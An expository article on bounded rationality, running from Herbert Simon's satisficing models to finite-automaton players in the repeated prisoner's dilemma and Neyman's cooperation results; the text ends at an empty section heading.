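# Bounded rationality from Herbert Simon to players with limited computation

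## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and strategies written as machines

Bounded rationality is choice by agents with limited knowledge, memory or computing ability. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1940s and 1950s that people cannot carry out the calculations that economic theory assumes, and that theory should describe how they actually choose. This idea was hard to model. From the mid-1980s, the mathematician Abraham Neyman, the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou and others modeled one part of it precisely by replacing the perfectly calculating players of standard game theory with small machines that have a limited number of internal states. They usually studied the prisoner's dilemma, played many times by the same two players.

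A game here consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell below lists the payoff to the player choosing the row, then the payoff to the player choosing the column. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2021) uses the same payoffs.

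| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. Players may also use a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among strategies with fixed probabilities, and some games have no equilibrium without one. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice is predictable can be beaten, so in equilibrium each shows heads with probability one half.

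Randomising does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defecting earns one point more whatever p is, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Each then earns 1, but would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

### When the players know the last round

Suppose the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma for T rounds, each seeing after every round what the other did and each caring about their total payoff. If both know T, the threat of punishment in later rounds cannot sustain cooperation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* sets out the standard argument, backward induction, which solves the game from its last round to its first. In the last round, both players defect whatever has happened before, because there are no later rounds to affect. Play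 in round T − 1 therefore cannot influence round T. The payoffs from other rounds are then constants, and adding a constant to every cell of the payoff matrix does not change which action is better. Both players defect in round T − 1 too, and the same reasoning carries back to round 1.

This argument assumes that players would choose sensibly after every possible history, including histories that their own strategies rule out. Nash equilibrium requires less, but the conclusion still holds. If players cooperated with positive probability in some equilibrium, pure or mixed, there would be a last round in which this happened. A player who cooperates in that round could instead defect then and in every later round. This would gain one point immediately and lose nothing later, because the player would have received 1 from mutual defection in each later round and still gets at least 1 by defecting.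 The switch therefore raises the player's total payoff, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

The result concerns what the players do, so their plans may still include cooperation that never happens. With T = 4, suppose both players plan to defect for three rounds and to cooperate in the fourth only if the other has cooperated in all of the first three. An opponent who cooperates for three rounds and then defects gets 0, 0, 0 and then 4, the same total as four rounds of mutual defection. Neither player gains by changing plans, so the pair is an equilibrium in which both defect in all four rounds.

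### Play without end

Without a last round, backward induction cannot start. Economists then commonly compare strategies by their long-run average payoff, the limit of the average over the first n rounds as n grows. Defecting for ever remains an equilibrium because repeating a one-round equilibrium in every round is an equilibrium of any repeated game, as Modica (2025) proves. When the others play this way, a player's action in one round does not change what they do later.

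The repeated game also has many other equilibria. In one, both players use a strategy called grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. A player who defects first gets 4 in that round and at most 1 in every later round, so their long-run average is at most 1, compared with 3 if they keep cooperating.

The folk theorem generalises the example. Game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone published it. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the table's four cells, with rational weights. Every feasible pair that gives each player at least 1 is the payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the endless game. The threshold is 1 because a player can secure that much by always defecting. To reach a given pair, the players repeat a fixed cycle of outcomes in the right proportions, and each responds to any departure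 by defecting for ever.

The bargains this supports can be very lopsided. Suppose the players repeat a cycle of three rounds, in which both cooperate once and player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the other two. Player 1 averages (3 + 4 + 4)/3, or 3⅔. Player 2 averages exactly 1 but has no reason to deviate, since deviating would also bring an average of 1. The folk theorem thus shows that cooperation is possible in endless play, but it rules out very few other outcomes.

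Long-run averages give no weight to any finite stretch of play, which is a strong assumption. But grim against grim is also an equilibrium with these payoffs when players weight each round at a fraction δ of the one before, as long as δ is at least 1/3.

### How many strategies there are

To check an equilibrium, one has to compare each player's strategy with every alternative, and the number of alternatives is very large. A strategy must specify an action for every situation that could arise. It only needs to respond to the opponent's past actions, because the player's own past actions follow from the strategy itself. There is one situation before round 1, two before round 2 (the opponent cooperated or defected), four before round 3, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T − 1) = 2^T − 1 over T rounds. With two possible actions in each situation, a player has 2^(2^T − 1) such strategies.

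That makes 8 plans for two rounds, 128 for three, and 2^1023, a 308-digit number, for ten. For a hundred rounds, Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies, written in decimal form, would have more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Most of these plans have a separate instruction for each of an astronomical number of histories, so no person follows them and no computer could store them. A theory of limited players needs a way to separate the simple strategies from the rest.

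### Four parts of a machine

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had each player choose a finite automaton, of the type that computer scientists call a Moore machine. (Robert Aumann had suggested finite automata for repeated games a few years earlier.) A machine has four parts:

- a finite set of states;
- an initial state, in which it starts;
- an output function, which assigns to each state one action, C or D;
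- a transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of current state and opponent's action.

In every round, the machine plays the action assigned to its current state, and the opponent's action then determines its state for the next round. This state is the machine's only memory. Rubinstein stresses that the machine is an abstract description of the mental process a player uses to choose an action, not an actual device.

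"Always defect" needs only one state, the smallest possible number. The machine plays D in that state, and both transitions lead back to it. "Always cooperate" is the same machine with C in place of D.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous action. A machine that plays it needs two states, one that plays C and one that plays D, and starts in the cooperating state. From either state, it moves to the cooperating state if the opponent plays C and to the defecting state if the opponent plays D.

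Grim has the same two states, actions and starting state, but differs in one transition. Once in the defecting state, it stays there whatever the opponent does.

Here is tit-for-tat against always defect.

| Round | State of tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperating | C | D | 0, 4 |
| 2 | defecting | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | defecting | D | D | 1, 1 |
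| 4 | defecting | D | D | 1, 1 |

Both players defect from round 2 onwards. Over ten rounds tit-for-tat collects 9 and always defect 13, a difference that comes entirely from the first round, and in endless play both average 1 per round. Replacing tit-for-tat with grim would give the same table. The two strategies differ against an opponent who defects in round 1 and then cooperates. Tit-for-tat defects in round 2 and cooperates again from round 3, while grim defects from round 2 onwards.

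Play between any two machines eventually settles into a repeating cycle, because the future of a match depends only on the pair of states the machines are in. Once a pair recurs, everything after it recurs too. A machine with two states and one with four can form only eight pairs, so a pair must recur by the ninth round. The long-run average payoff therefore always exists when machines play, and it equals the average over the cycle.

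### Why count states

The size of a machine is its number of states. One can always add useless states to a machine without changing the strategy it plays, but the size of the smallest machine for a strategy depends only on the strategy. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define the complexity of a strategy as the number of distinct strategies it induces across all the subgames, that is, the number of different plans it can prescribe for the rest of the game after some history of play. They show that this number equals the size of the smallest machine that describes the strategy.

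A strategy's continuation after a given history is the plan that remains. A machine in a given state has only one possible future plan, so two histories that leave different continuations must lead to different states. The machine therefore needs at least one state per continuation. One per continuation is also enough, because each state can play the first action of its continuation, and each transition can lead to the state for the plan that remains after the opponent's move.

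Always defect needs one state, because its continuation, the plan that remains, is the same after every history. Tit-for-tat has two continuations and needs two states. After the opponent plays C, the remaining plan is tit-for-tat itself, and after D it is the version that opens with D. A strategy that cooperates, punishes a defection with three rounds of D and then forgives needs four states, because it must keep track of how many rounds of punishment are left. Some strategies have infinitely many continuations, so no finite machine can play them. One example is to play C, then D, then C and two D's, then C and three D's, and so on.

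Neyman proves a slightly different version of the result for infinitely repeated games. His count covers only histories that can occur when the player follows the strategy, which suits machines like those above, whose transitions depend only on the opponent's actions. Kalai and Stanford also count what the player would do after departing from it.

Rubinstein is among the critics of using the number of states to measure complexity. In the 1986 paper he calls the measure naive and notes that other measures might account for how complicated the transitions are. Counted by states, tit-for-tat and grim are equally complex, although tit-for-tat must respond to the opponent in both of its states and grim in only one. The measure also leaves out the work of finding a good rule, which may be much harder than operating one.

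Requiring players to use finite machines, with no limit on size, changes little in infinitely repeated games. Finite machines can play the strategies behind the folk theorem. A machine needs at most n states to play a cycle of n rounds and one more for punishment, so four are enough for the lopsided three-round bargain. More generally, Kalai and Stanford find that strategies of finite complexity can approximate every payoff of a subgame perfect equilibrium, the stricter kind in which players choose well after every history. The results change when the number of states is limited. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that a bound on complexity, even a very large one, can restore cooperation in games of known length.

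Such a bound matters because a machine needs states to count rounds. Suppose the opponent plays grim for T rounds. A player who first defects in round k earns 3 in each of the k − 1 rounds before it, 4 in round k and 1 in each round after, a total of T + 2k + 1. Each round of waiting adds two points, so the best response is to cooperate for T − 1 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 3T + 1 points, compared with 3T for cooperating throughout.

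A machine has no clock, however, and it receives the same input every round from an opponent who always cooperates. It can defect in the last round only by being in a different state from the ones it used before. If it repeated a state during the first T − 1 rounds, it would keep cycling through cooperating states and never defect. It therefore needs T − 1 different states for those rounds and one more for the final defection. In a game of 100 rounds, a machine needs only one state to earn 300 points by cooperating throughout, but 100 states to earn 301 by defecting at the end.

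## Simon's account of how people choose

Simon used the word satisficing for taking the first option found that is good enough, instead of searching for the best. The aspiration level is the threshold for good enough. A player whose aspiration level is 300 points has no reason to look for the 100-state machine that earns 301. Simon came to both ideas by studying how organisations make decisions, decades before game theorists used machines as players.

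### From a playground budget to a theory of choice

In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied how the city of Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly, and they kept quarrelling over how to divide spending between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled being puzzled by this, because the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims and did not seem to be competing for power. According to his economics textbooks, they should simply have moved money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good.

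The officials could not do this, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar spent on maintenance or supervision did. Each relied instead on a narrower idea of what a playground was for. The public works administrator thought of it as a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator as a place where children played together with adult guidance. Simon later found a similar pattern among business executives who had read the same case about a company in difficulty. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

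Egidi (2017), in *Paths in contemporary economics and sciences of artificial intelligence*, traces bounded rationality to Simon's doctoral dissertation, which became the book *Administrative Behavior* in 1947. In it, Simon criticized the classical model of choice, which assumes that people know all their options, know or can calculate the consequences of each, are certain how they value those consequences now and in future, and can compare them all on one scale. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*, finds the concept of satisficing already in this book. Simon was more modest in his Nobel lecture, saying that the book had mostly described bounded rationality negatively, as whatever falls short of omniscience, and that a theory also needed to explain how people with such limits choose.

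Simon worked towards a theory of how people choose in discussions with four colleagues in the summer of 1952. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), he proposed a model for "organisms of limited computational ability". He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with military funding. He postponed the question of how a person might set an aspiration level rationally. The journal version, published under the same title in 1955, has an appendix that answers this question for a person selling a house. A companion paper of 1956 dealt with the environment in which a choice takes place.

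Simon's vocabulary came later than his ideas. In his 1955 paper he contrasted "limited" with "global" rationality. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, point out that the phrase "bounded rationality" does not appear in that paper and that Simon first used it in 1957. Daston (2015), in *Simon and the Sirens*, credits the term to his 1957 book *Models of Man*. The word "satisficing" dates from his 1956 paper, according to Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) in *Satisficing*.

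### The model of 1955

Simon began with elements his model shares with the classical one. A person has a set of options but considers only some of them. Each option can lead to one or more outcomes, and each outcome has a payoff. The person may also know how likely each outcome is.

The prisoner's dilemma, played once, fits this scheme. Cooperating can lead to a payoff of 3 or 0, and defecting to 4 or 1, depending on what the other player does. Simon listed three classical rules for choosing. A cautious player picks the option whose worst payoff is highest, and so defects, since 1 is better than 0. A player who knows the probabilities picks the option with the highest average payoff, and so also defects. A player who knows exactly which outcome will follow each option picks the option with the best outcome.

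Simon objected that these rules demand too much. They require a definite payoff for every possible outcome, and a consistent ranking of them all. He wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. His main simplification was a payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The person then chooses in two steps:

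1. Look for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. Look for an option that can lead only to outcomes in that set.

Finding such an option guarantees a satisfactory result, but there may not be one. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player regards a payoff of 3 or more as satisfactory. Cooperating could yield 0 and defecting could yield 1, so neither option qualifies. If the player's aspiration level falls to 1, only defecting qualifies.

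One objection to a two-valued payoff is that it discards information people care about. If a seller regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory, then $16,000 and $25,000 count as equally good, although anyone would prefer the larger sum. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller never gets to choose between the two prices. He also argued that a two-valued payoff can be a fair approximation when extra money beyond a certain point adds little satisfaction.

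#### Gathering information

People often do not know at first what their options lead to. In Simon's account, a person starts with a rough idea, picks out some clearly satisfactory outcomes, and then collects information only about options that seem likely to lead to them. The search ends when the person finds an option that leads only to those outcomes.

Simon thought chess players work this way. A player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then checks the opponent's possible replies. If one of them spoils the plan, the player drops the move and tries another. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. In two positions that he worked through himself, this method left fewer than 100 to examine. He noted that the saving depends on players being able to recognise a good part of the positions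 that really are won.

#### Payoffs on different scales

Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasant work and prestige, but have no rate for trading one against another. The classical model requires such a rate. Simon instead gave each consideration its own threshold and counted a job as satisfactory if it met them all. The same method works for a group whose members want different things, with one threshold for each member. It also works for an option with several possible outcomes. If every outcome must meet the same threshold, that threshold is a guaranteed minimum.

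#### Which option, and what if there is none

If several options are satisfactory, the person takes the first one found. The order of search therefore affects the choice, and a complete theory would have to predict that order. Simon admitted that he had no theory that did this for chess. He did not need one for a house sale, because the offers arrive in a definite order.

When no option is satisfactory, a person can lower the standard or consider more options. Simon suggested, as what he called a vague principle, that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. This makes it likely that at least one option will eventually be satisfactory, but that few will be at the same time. He described people who keep their standard and consider more options as more persistent. He had given students and friends a problem in which one option promised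 either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. Instead of choosing from the list, they tried to invent safer options that the problem did not allow.

### Selling a house

The appendix of the 1955 paper describes a seller who sets an acceptance price each day, takes the best offer above it, and otherwise waits. Suppose one offer arrives each day and is equally likely to be any price from $100,000 to $200,000. With an acceptance price of $180,000, one offer in five is high enough, so the seller waits 5 days on average. Acceptable offers are spread evenly between $180,000 and $200,000, so the average sale price is $190,000. With an acceptance price of $150,000, the seller waits 2 days on average and the average sale price is $175,000.

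Simon showed that a fully informed seller would set each day's acceptance price equal to the average amount the seller can expect by turning down that day's offer and continuing in the best way. Suppose the house must be sold within five days. On day 5 the seller takes whatever comes, which is 150 on average, so the right acceptance price on day 4 is 150. A seller on day 4 therefore has an even chance of an offer above 150, which would average 175, and an even chance of having to wait for day 5's average of 150. The average of the two is 162.5, which is the right price for day 3. Working back in the same way gives 169.5 for day 2 and 174.2 for day 1. This is backward induction again, but without an opponent.

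The calculation needs the probability of every possible offer on every remaining day. Simon thought that sellers without this knowledge start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations". A simple version starts at 190 and lowers the price by 10 after each day without a sale. With offers between 100 and 200, the house sells after 3.7 days on average, for about 182. A seller who knew the range could hold out for a fixed price of about 173 and get about 186, or 4 more, in the same average time.

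The simple rule has an advantage when the seller misjudges the market. If offers actually range from 50 to 150, a seller who insists on 173 never sells, while one who comes down by 10 a day sells after 8.7 days on average, for about 132.

### An organism looking for food

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how simple a chooser could be and still behave adaptively. He imagined an organism that needs only food, in an environment that is bare except for small heaps of it. The organism moves along branching paths, with d paths leading onward from each point. A fraction p of the points, scattered at random, hold food. The organism can see v moves ahead, and it starves if it makes H moves without eating. Its rule is to wander at random until it sees food, then go straight to it.

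Each move brings d^v new points into view. The organism needs up to v moves to reach food once it has seen it, which leaves H − v moves for exploring. It starves if none of the points it sees in that time holds food, so

probability of surviving to the next meal = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v)d^v).

Suppose three paths lead on from each point, one point in a hundred holds food, and the organism can go 30 moves without eating. If it sees three moves ahead, each move reveals 27 new points. In 27 moves of exploring it sees 729 points, and the chance that all of them are empty is 0.99^729, or about 1 in 1,500. If it sees only two moves ahead, it sees 252 points, and the chance of starving rises to about 1 in 13. Doubling its food reserve to 60 moves would lower that only to about 1 in 190, so in this environment seeing one move further reduces the risk of starving more than doubling the reserve does.

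The rule stays the same in these examples, but its success varies. If food is ten times rarer, the organism that sees three moves ahead starves almost half the time. The rule also suits this environment because the food lies at random, so the organism can't learn where the next heap will be. If heaps came in clusters, an organism that remembered where it had last eaten would do better.

Simon extended the argument to an organism with several needs, such as food and water. If its reserves are large enough, it can meet these needs without a utility function, the single scale on which the classical model weighs one want against another. Simon designed the environment and did not measure any animals, so the example shows that a very simple rule can produce adaptive behaviour, but not that any real creature uses this rule.

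### Substantive and procedural rationality

These models judge a choice partly by how a person reaches it. In his 1970s essay *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon named two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is the right way to achieve given goals in given circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

Simon's example is the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The prices and contents of the foods determine the substantively rational diet, so an economist can work it out without knowing anything about the person who will eat it. A procedural theory concerns the method of finding that diet. The distinction matters little when the method is easy, but it matters a great deal for a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities. Checking every route would find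 the shortest, but the number of routes grows so fast that no computer can check them all for a large problem. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions.

People can also miss the best choice when the calculation is trivial. In some experiments, people guess the next symbol in a random sequence of 70% Xs and 30% Os, and earn a reward for each correct guess. Someone who always guesses X is right 70% of the time. Most people look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists who took part at RAND. Looking for patterns is often sensible, but it doesn't help when the sequence is random.

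### Is satisficing only optimisation with search costs?

In 1961 the economist George Stigler analysed search as an ordinary economic activity, using the purchase of a second-hand car as an example. A buyer should keep looking until the expected gain from looking further no longer covers the cost. On this view, a person who satisfices, stopping at a good enough option, is still maximising once the cost of searching is counted.

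The house seller example shows how strong this objection is. A seller with an offer of 180 in hand has a 1 in 5 chance that the next offer will be better, and a better offer exceeds 180 by 10 on average. The expected gain from waiting one more day is therefore 2. If a day of waiting costs 2, then 180 is the best acceptance price. By the same reasoning, 150 is the best acceptance price when a day costs 12.5.

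| Acceptance price | Average wait in days | Average sale | Net, if a day costs 2 | Net, if a day costs 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.25 | 160 | 157.5 | 144.4 |
| 150 | 2 | 175 | 171 | 150 |
| 180 | 5 | 190 | 180 | 127.5 |
| 190 | 10 | 195 | 175 | 70 |

An acceptance price of d is optimal when a day costs (200 − d)²/200, so any fixed price between 100 and 200 is optimal for some cost. An economist who sees only a seller's acceptance price can therefore always find a cost for which the seller is maximising.

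Simon knew this, since his own appendix derives an optimal aspiration level. He even allowed that in the long run, aspiration levels that adjust to experience might lead to the same choices as optimal search. But he replied that Stigler's rule gives people more to know and calculate. They must estimate the cost of further search and the gain it would bring, in a situation that was already too complicated to calculate. As Simon put it in the Nobel lecture, decision-makers must now find not only their supply and demand curves but also the costs and benefits of knowing those curves more accurately. A satisficing seller needs only a price and a way of changing it.

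Milton Friedman gave economists' standard answer to this in 1953, arguing that a theory does not have to describe how people think, as long as they behave as if they had made the calculations. Simon replied that the data economists usually cite cannot settle the matter. Demand curves slope downwards, for example, but the economist Gary Becker had shown that they would do so under many rules of choice, including irrational ones, because people can buy less when the price rises. Simon therefore wanted economists to observe decisions directly.

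Some of the evidence since then favours satisficing, but not all of it separates the two theories. Artinger and colleagues report an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin in which people had to work out the value of each option from a set of positive and negative numbers. The participants moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when they found one above a threshold, as Simon's model predicts. But optimal search often also means stopping at a threshold. In other experiments, people who could learn from experience stopped close to the optimal point.

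Artinger and Gigerenzer found that almost all the used-car dealers they studied online start with a high price and lower it at fixed intervals until the car sells. A falling price alone does not rule out optimisation, since a seller with a deadline should also lower the price, as the five-day example shows. But the same dealership often asks different prices for two nearly identical cars simply because one has been on the lot longer, which is harder to explain as optimisation. A standard equilibrium model matched the average price and the spread of prices in this market, but not how dealers changed their prices over time.

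Artinger and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the situation. When people know the possible offers, their probabilities and the cost of waiting, they can calculate the optimum, and satisficing with the right threshold often reaches it. When they do not know the possible outcomes, or when no computer could finish the calculation, they have no optimum to work towards. An observer can still describe their choices afterwards as optimal for some cost, but this would not have helped them choose.

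### From limited people to limited players

In the examples so far, nobody tries to anticipate the person's choices. A market with a few large firms is different, because each firm's best output depends on what the others produce. Simon called this the problem of outguessing. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had identified it in the nineteenth century, and Simon described it as the "permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory". Cournot's solution was for each firm to observe what its competitors produce and assume that they will go on producing it. Simon saw this as an assumption about the firms' decision procedure, as were the alternatives that later economists proposed.

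Simon argued in his Nobel lecture that game theory's main achievement was to show that it is almost impossible to define rationality unambiguously when each player tries to anticipate the others. In the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who always defect are in equilibrium, as are two who play grim, so a player cannot choose between these strategies using the definition of equilibrium alone.

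Game theorists took up limited rationality in a different form. The economists Marschak and McGuire suggested in 1971 that finite automata could represent decision-makers with limited abilities, and Aumann proposed using them in repeated games in a 1981 survey. Other theorists later kept the exact payoffs but let players make random mistakes, as in logit choice, where players are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so.

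The automaton models include only part of Simon's idea. A machine has limited memory, but the player who selects it may compare all the available machines and pick the best, which is the kind of search Simon thought people could not carry out. Simon and Rubinstein argued in letters in 1996 and 1997 about the purpose of such models. Limiting memory gave game theorists a list of strategies short enough to examine. Machines with at most two states can play only 26 different strategies in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, few enough for a theorist to compare by hand. Two of these, always cooperate and always defect, need one state, and the other 24 need two states with different actions. There are two choices for the starting action, three pairs of transitions from the starting state that can lead to the other state, and four pairs of transitions from there, which gives 2 × 3 × 4 =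 24.

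## A cap on memory and cooperation in games of known length

A cap on states sets a fixed limit on the size of the machine a player may use, with no penalty for using states within the limit. In a game of T rounds, a machine needs T states to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so backward induction cannot start if the cap is below T. Neyman's 1985 paper covers this case and a more surprising one, in which the players have far more states than the game has rounds.

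### Caps below the number of rounds

If both caps are at least 2 and less than T, tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate in every round. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents this as Neyman's "ingenious resolution" of the paradox that players who know which round is last never cooperate.

In each round a player earns 3 points if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting. Against tit-for-tat, defecting before the last round therefore gains 1 point immediately and loses 3 in the next round, while defecting in the last round gains 1 point with no later loss. Over T rounds, a player who defects n times before the last round earns 3T − 2n points, plus 1 for also defecting in the last. Steady cooperation earns 3T points, so the only plan that does better is to defect in the last round alone.

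Here are some plans against tit-for-tat in a ten-round game.

| Plan | Total | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 | 1 |
| Defect in round 10 only | 31 | 10 |
| Defect in rounds 9 and 10 | 29 | 9 |
| Defect in rounds 5 and 10 | 29 | 5 |
| Always defect | 13 | 1 |

The five-state machine in the fourth row cycles through four cooperating states and one defecting state, so it can defect in round 10 only by also defecting in round 5. The defection in round 5 loses more than the one in round 10 gains. Mixing plans does not help either, because the average of totals no higher than 30 is no higher than 30.

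The caps must be at least 2 because tit-for-tat has two states. With one state each, both players would always defect, so cooperation requires some memory. However, it is still an equilibrium for both players to always defect, whatever the caps are.

A low cap on one player's memory is enough to sustain a good deal of cooperation. In a ten-round game, suppose player 1's machine is limited to some number of states from two to eight, while player 2's can have at least ten. Player 1 plays grim. Player 2 cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, or defects for good as soon as player 1 defects. Player 2 gets 31, the most anyone can get against grim. Player 1 gets 27 and would get 29 by defecting from round 9, but that takes nine states. Defecting from round 8 would again give 27, and starting earlier would give less, so neither player can gain by changing machines.

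Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, uses a simpler game to isolate the role of counting. In each of T rounds, two players choose whether to continue or stop, and the game ends as soon as either stops. They get 3 each when both continue and 1 each when both stop. A player who stops alone gets 5, and the other gets 0. The best reply to someone who will stop in round t > 1 is to stop in round t − 1, so without a cap on memory the only equilibrium outcome is that both stop in round 1. (If stopping alone brought 4 instead of 5, stopping one round earlier would bring the same total, so planning to stop together in any round would be an equilibrium.)

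A machine in this game can only count rounds, because the game ends as soon as the opponent does anything other than continue. Stopping in round t takes t states, and never stopping takes one. Rubinstein's Proposition 9.2 follows almost immediately. If both players have a cap of at least T states, stopping in round 1 is still the only equilibrium. If the cap is lower than T, there are exactly two equilibria without mixing, one in which both players stop in round 1 and one in which neither ever stops.

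Rubinstein thinks it is reasonable to model the difficulty of counting in some settings, such as when someone is told to turn right at the seventeenth intersection. But a cap below T is a strong assumption for a game of ten or a hundred rounds, because most people can count that high.

### Filling the opponent's memory with messages

A player able to count the rounds may still not do so because other tasks take up its memory. Rubinstein's Proposition 9.3 shows this in the stopping game, to which he adds a message that a machine sends whenever it continues. The message has no effect on the payoffs. For example, with T = 10, the cap could be 102 states, about ten times as many as a machine needs to count the rounds.

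Each player has a list of 100 possible messages, and the two lists have none in common. Say player 1's messages have the numbers 1 to 100 and player 2's the numbers 101 to 200. Each player draws one of their own messages at random, with equal probabilities, and uses a machine with these states:

| State | How many | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | Continues and sends its own message |
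| Reply | 100, one for each message the opponent might send | Continues and sends that message back, as long as its own message keeps coming back |
| Stop | 1 | Stops the game |

If player 1 draws 17 and player 2 draws 164, they send those numbers in round 1. In round 2 player 1 sends 164 and player 2 sends 17, and they go on like this until the end. A machine that does not get its own message back stops in the next round. Neither makes a mistake, so both continue for all ten rounds and get 30.

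A player who stopped in round 10 would get 32, but stopping alone in round 9 would bring only 29, so the timing has to be exact. After receiving 164, the machine must send 164 in rounds 2 to 9 and then stop, which takes eight different reply states instead of the ordinary machine's one. The seven extra states can only come from those that answer other messages, which leaves the machine with no reply to seven of the 100 messages it might receive. If it receives one of those, the best it can do is stop in round 2, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8.

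So the player gains 2 points with probability 1/100 and loses 22 points with probability 7/100, for an average loss of about 1.5 points. Counting for more messages multiplies both the gain and the loss. The random draw is essential because if player 1 knew which message was coming, one reply would be enough and the other 99 reply states would be free for counting.

Rubinstein states the proposition for any game of at least two rounds, but by this count the game needs at least four. In a three-round game, each reply state can lead directly to the stop state, so a machine can answer every message and still stop in round 3 without an extra state. The cap can be arbitrarily large, because the list of messages can always grow with it. Rubinstein compares the idea to the familiar manoeuvre of distracting an opponent to prevent an unwanted move.

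### Strings of actions in place of messages

Players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can't send separate messages, so they must communicate through their actions. A string of d actions, each C or D, can encode any one of 2^d messages. The players can't cooperate fully during the rounds they use to communicate.

The theorem that Neyman announced in 1985 covers caps both smaller and larger than T. As he later restated it, for every positive integer k there is a number T0 such that if T is at least T0 and both caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/k of the cooperative payoff, which is 3 here. With k = 10, for example, the caps can range from the tenth root of T to its tenth power, and a long enough game has an equilibrium in which each player averages at least 2.9. The original paper is three pages long, and Golbeck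 (2005), in *Finite Automata to Represent Bounded Rationality*, credits the proof to the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, who published it in 1994.

*Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on that proof, lays out the construction in steps and calls the strings "business cards". The construction looks like this in a game of 1,000 rounds with cards of six actions.

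1. In rounds 1 to 6, each player plays a card, which is one of the 64 possible strings of six actions, drawn at random.
2. In rounds 7 to 12, each player plays the opposite of the card, with C for every D and D for every C.
3. The remaining 988 rounds consist of 19 cycles of 52 rounds. In each cycle, both players cooperate for 45 rounds and defect once as a marker. They then spend six rounds combining the two cards, playing C in each position where the cards agree and D where they differ.
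4. A player who sees any wrong action defects in every later round.

The second step evens out the scores. Without it, a card with many D's would earn more than one with many C's, so players would choose the more profitable card instead of drawing one at random. By the end of round 12, each player has defected six times and seen the opponent cooperate six times, earning 6 + 18 = 24 points whatever the cards were. The combined string in the third step also gives both players the same score, since they play the same action in every position. A player must know both cards to play it.

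On average, each player earns 24 points in the opening and 148 in each cycle, for a total of 2,836, or about 2.84 per round. Without the marker, two different cards could produce the same repeating pattern, and a machine could then use the same states for both.

A machine must be ready for any of the opponent's 64 cards. It has to remember the card through all 45 rounds of cooperation while also counting the rounds, so it needs 52 states for each card, or 3,328 in all. Reading the card in the opening takes another 63 states, checking that the opponent plays the card's opposite takes 384, and punishment takes one. The total is 3,776 states, enough to count to 1,000 three times if they were used only for counting.

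The machine passes through the same 52 states in every cycle, so its state does not show whether it is in the third cycle or the nineteenth. To gain one point by defecting the last time the opponent cooperates, a player needs a different state for nearly every one of the 988 rounds, which takes about 900 extra states for a single card. The player could free almost 400 by no longer checking the opponent's opening moves, but the rest would have to come from the states for about ten other cards. If the opponent draws one of those cards, the machine fails in the first cycle, the opponent defects until the end, and the player's total falls to about 1,100. The player would risk losing about 1,700 points with a probability of 10 in 64 to gain one point with a probability of 1 in 64.

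### From polynomial to exponential caps

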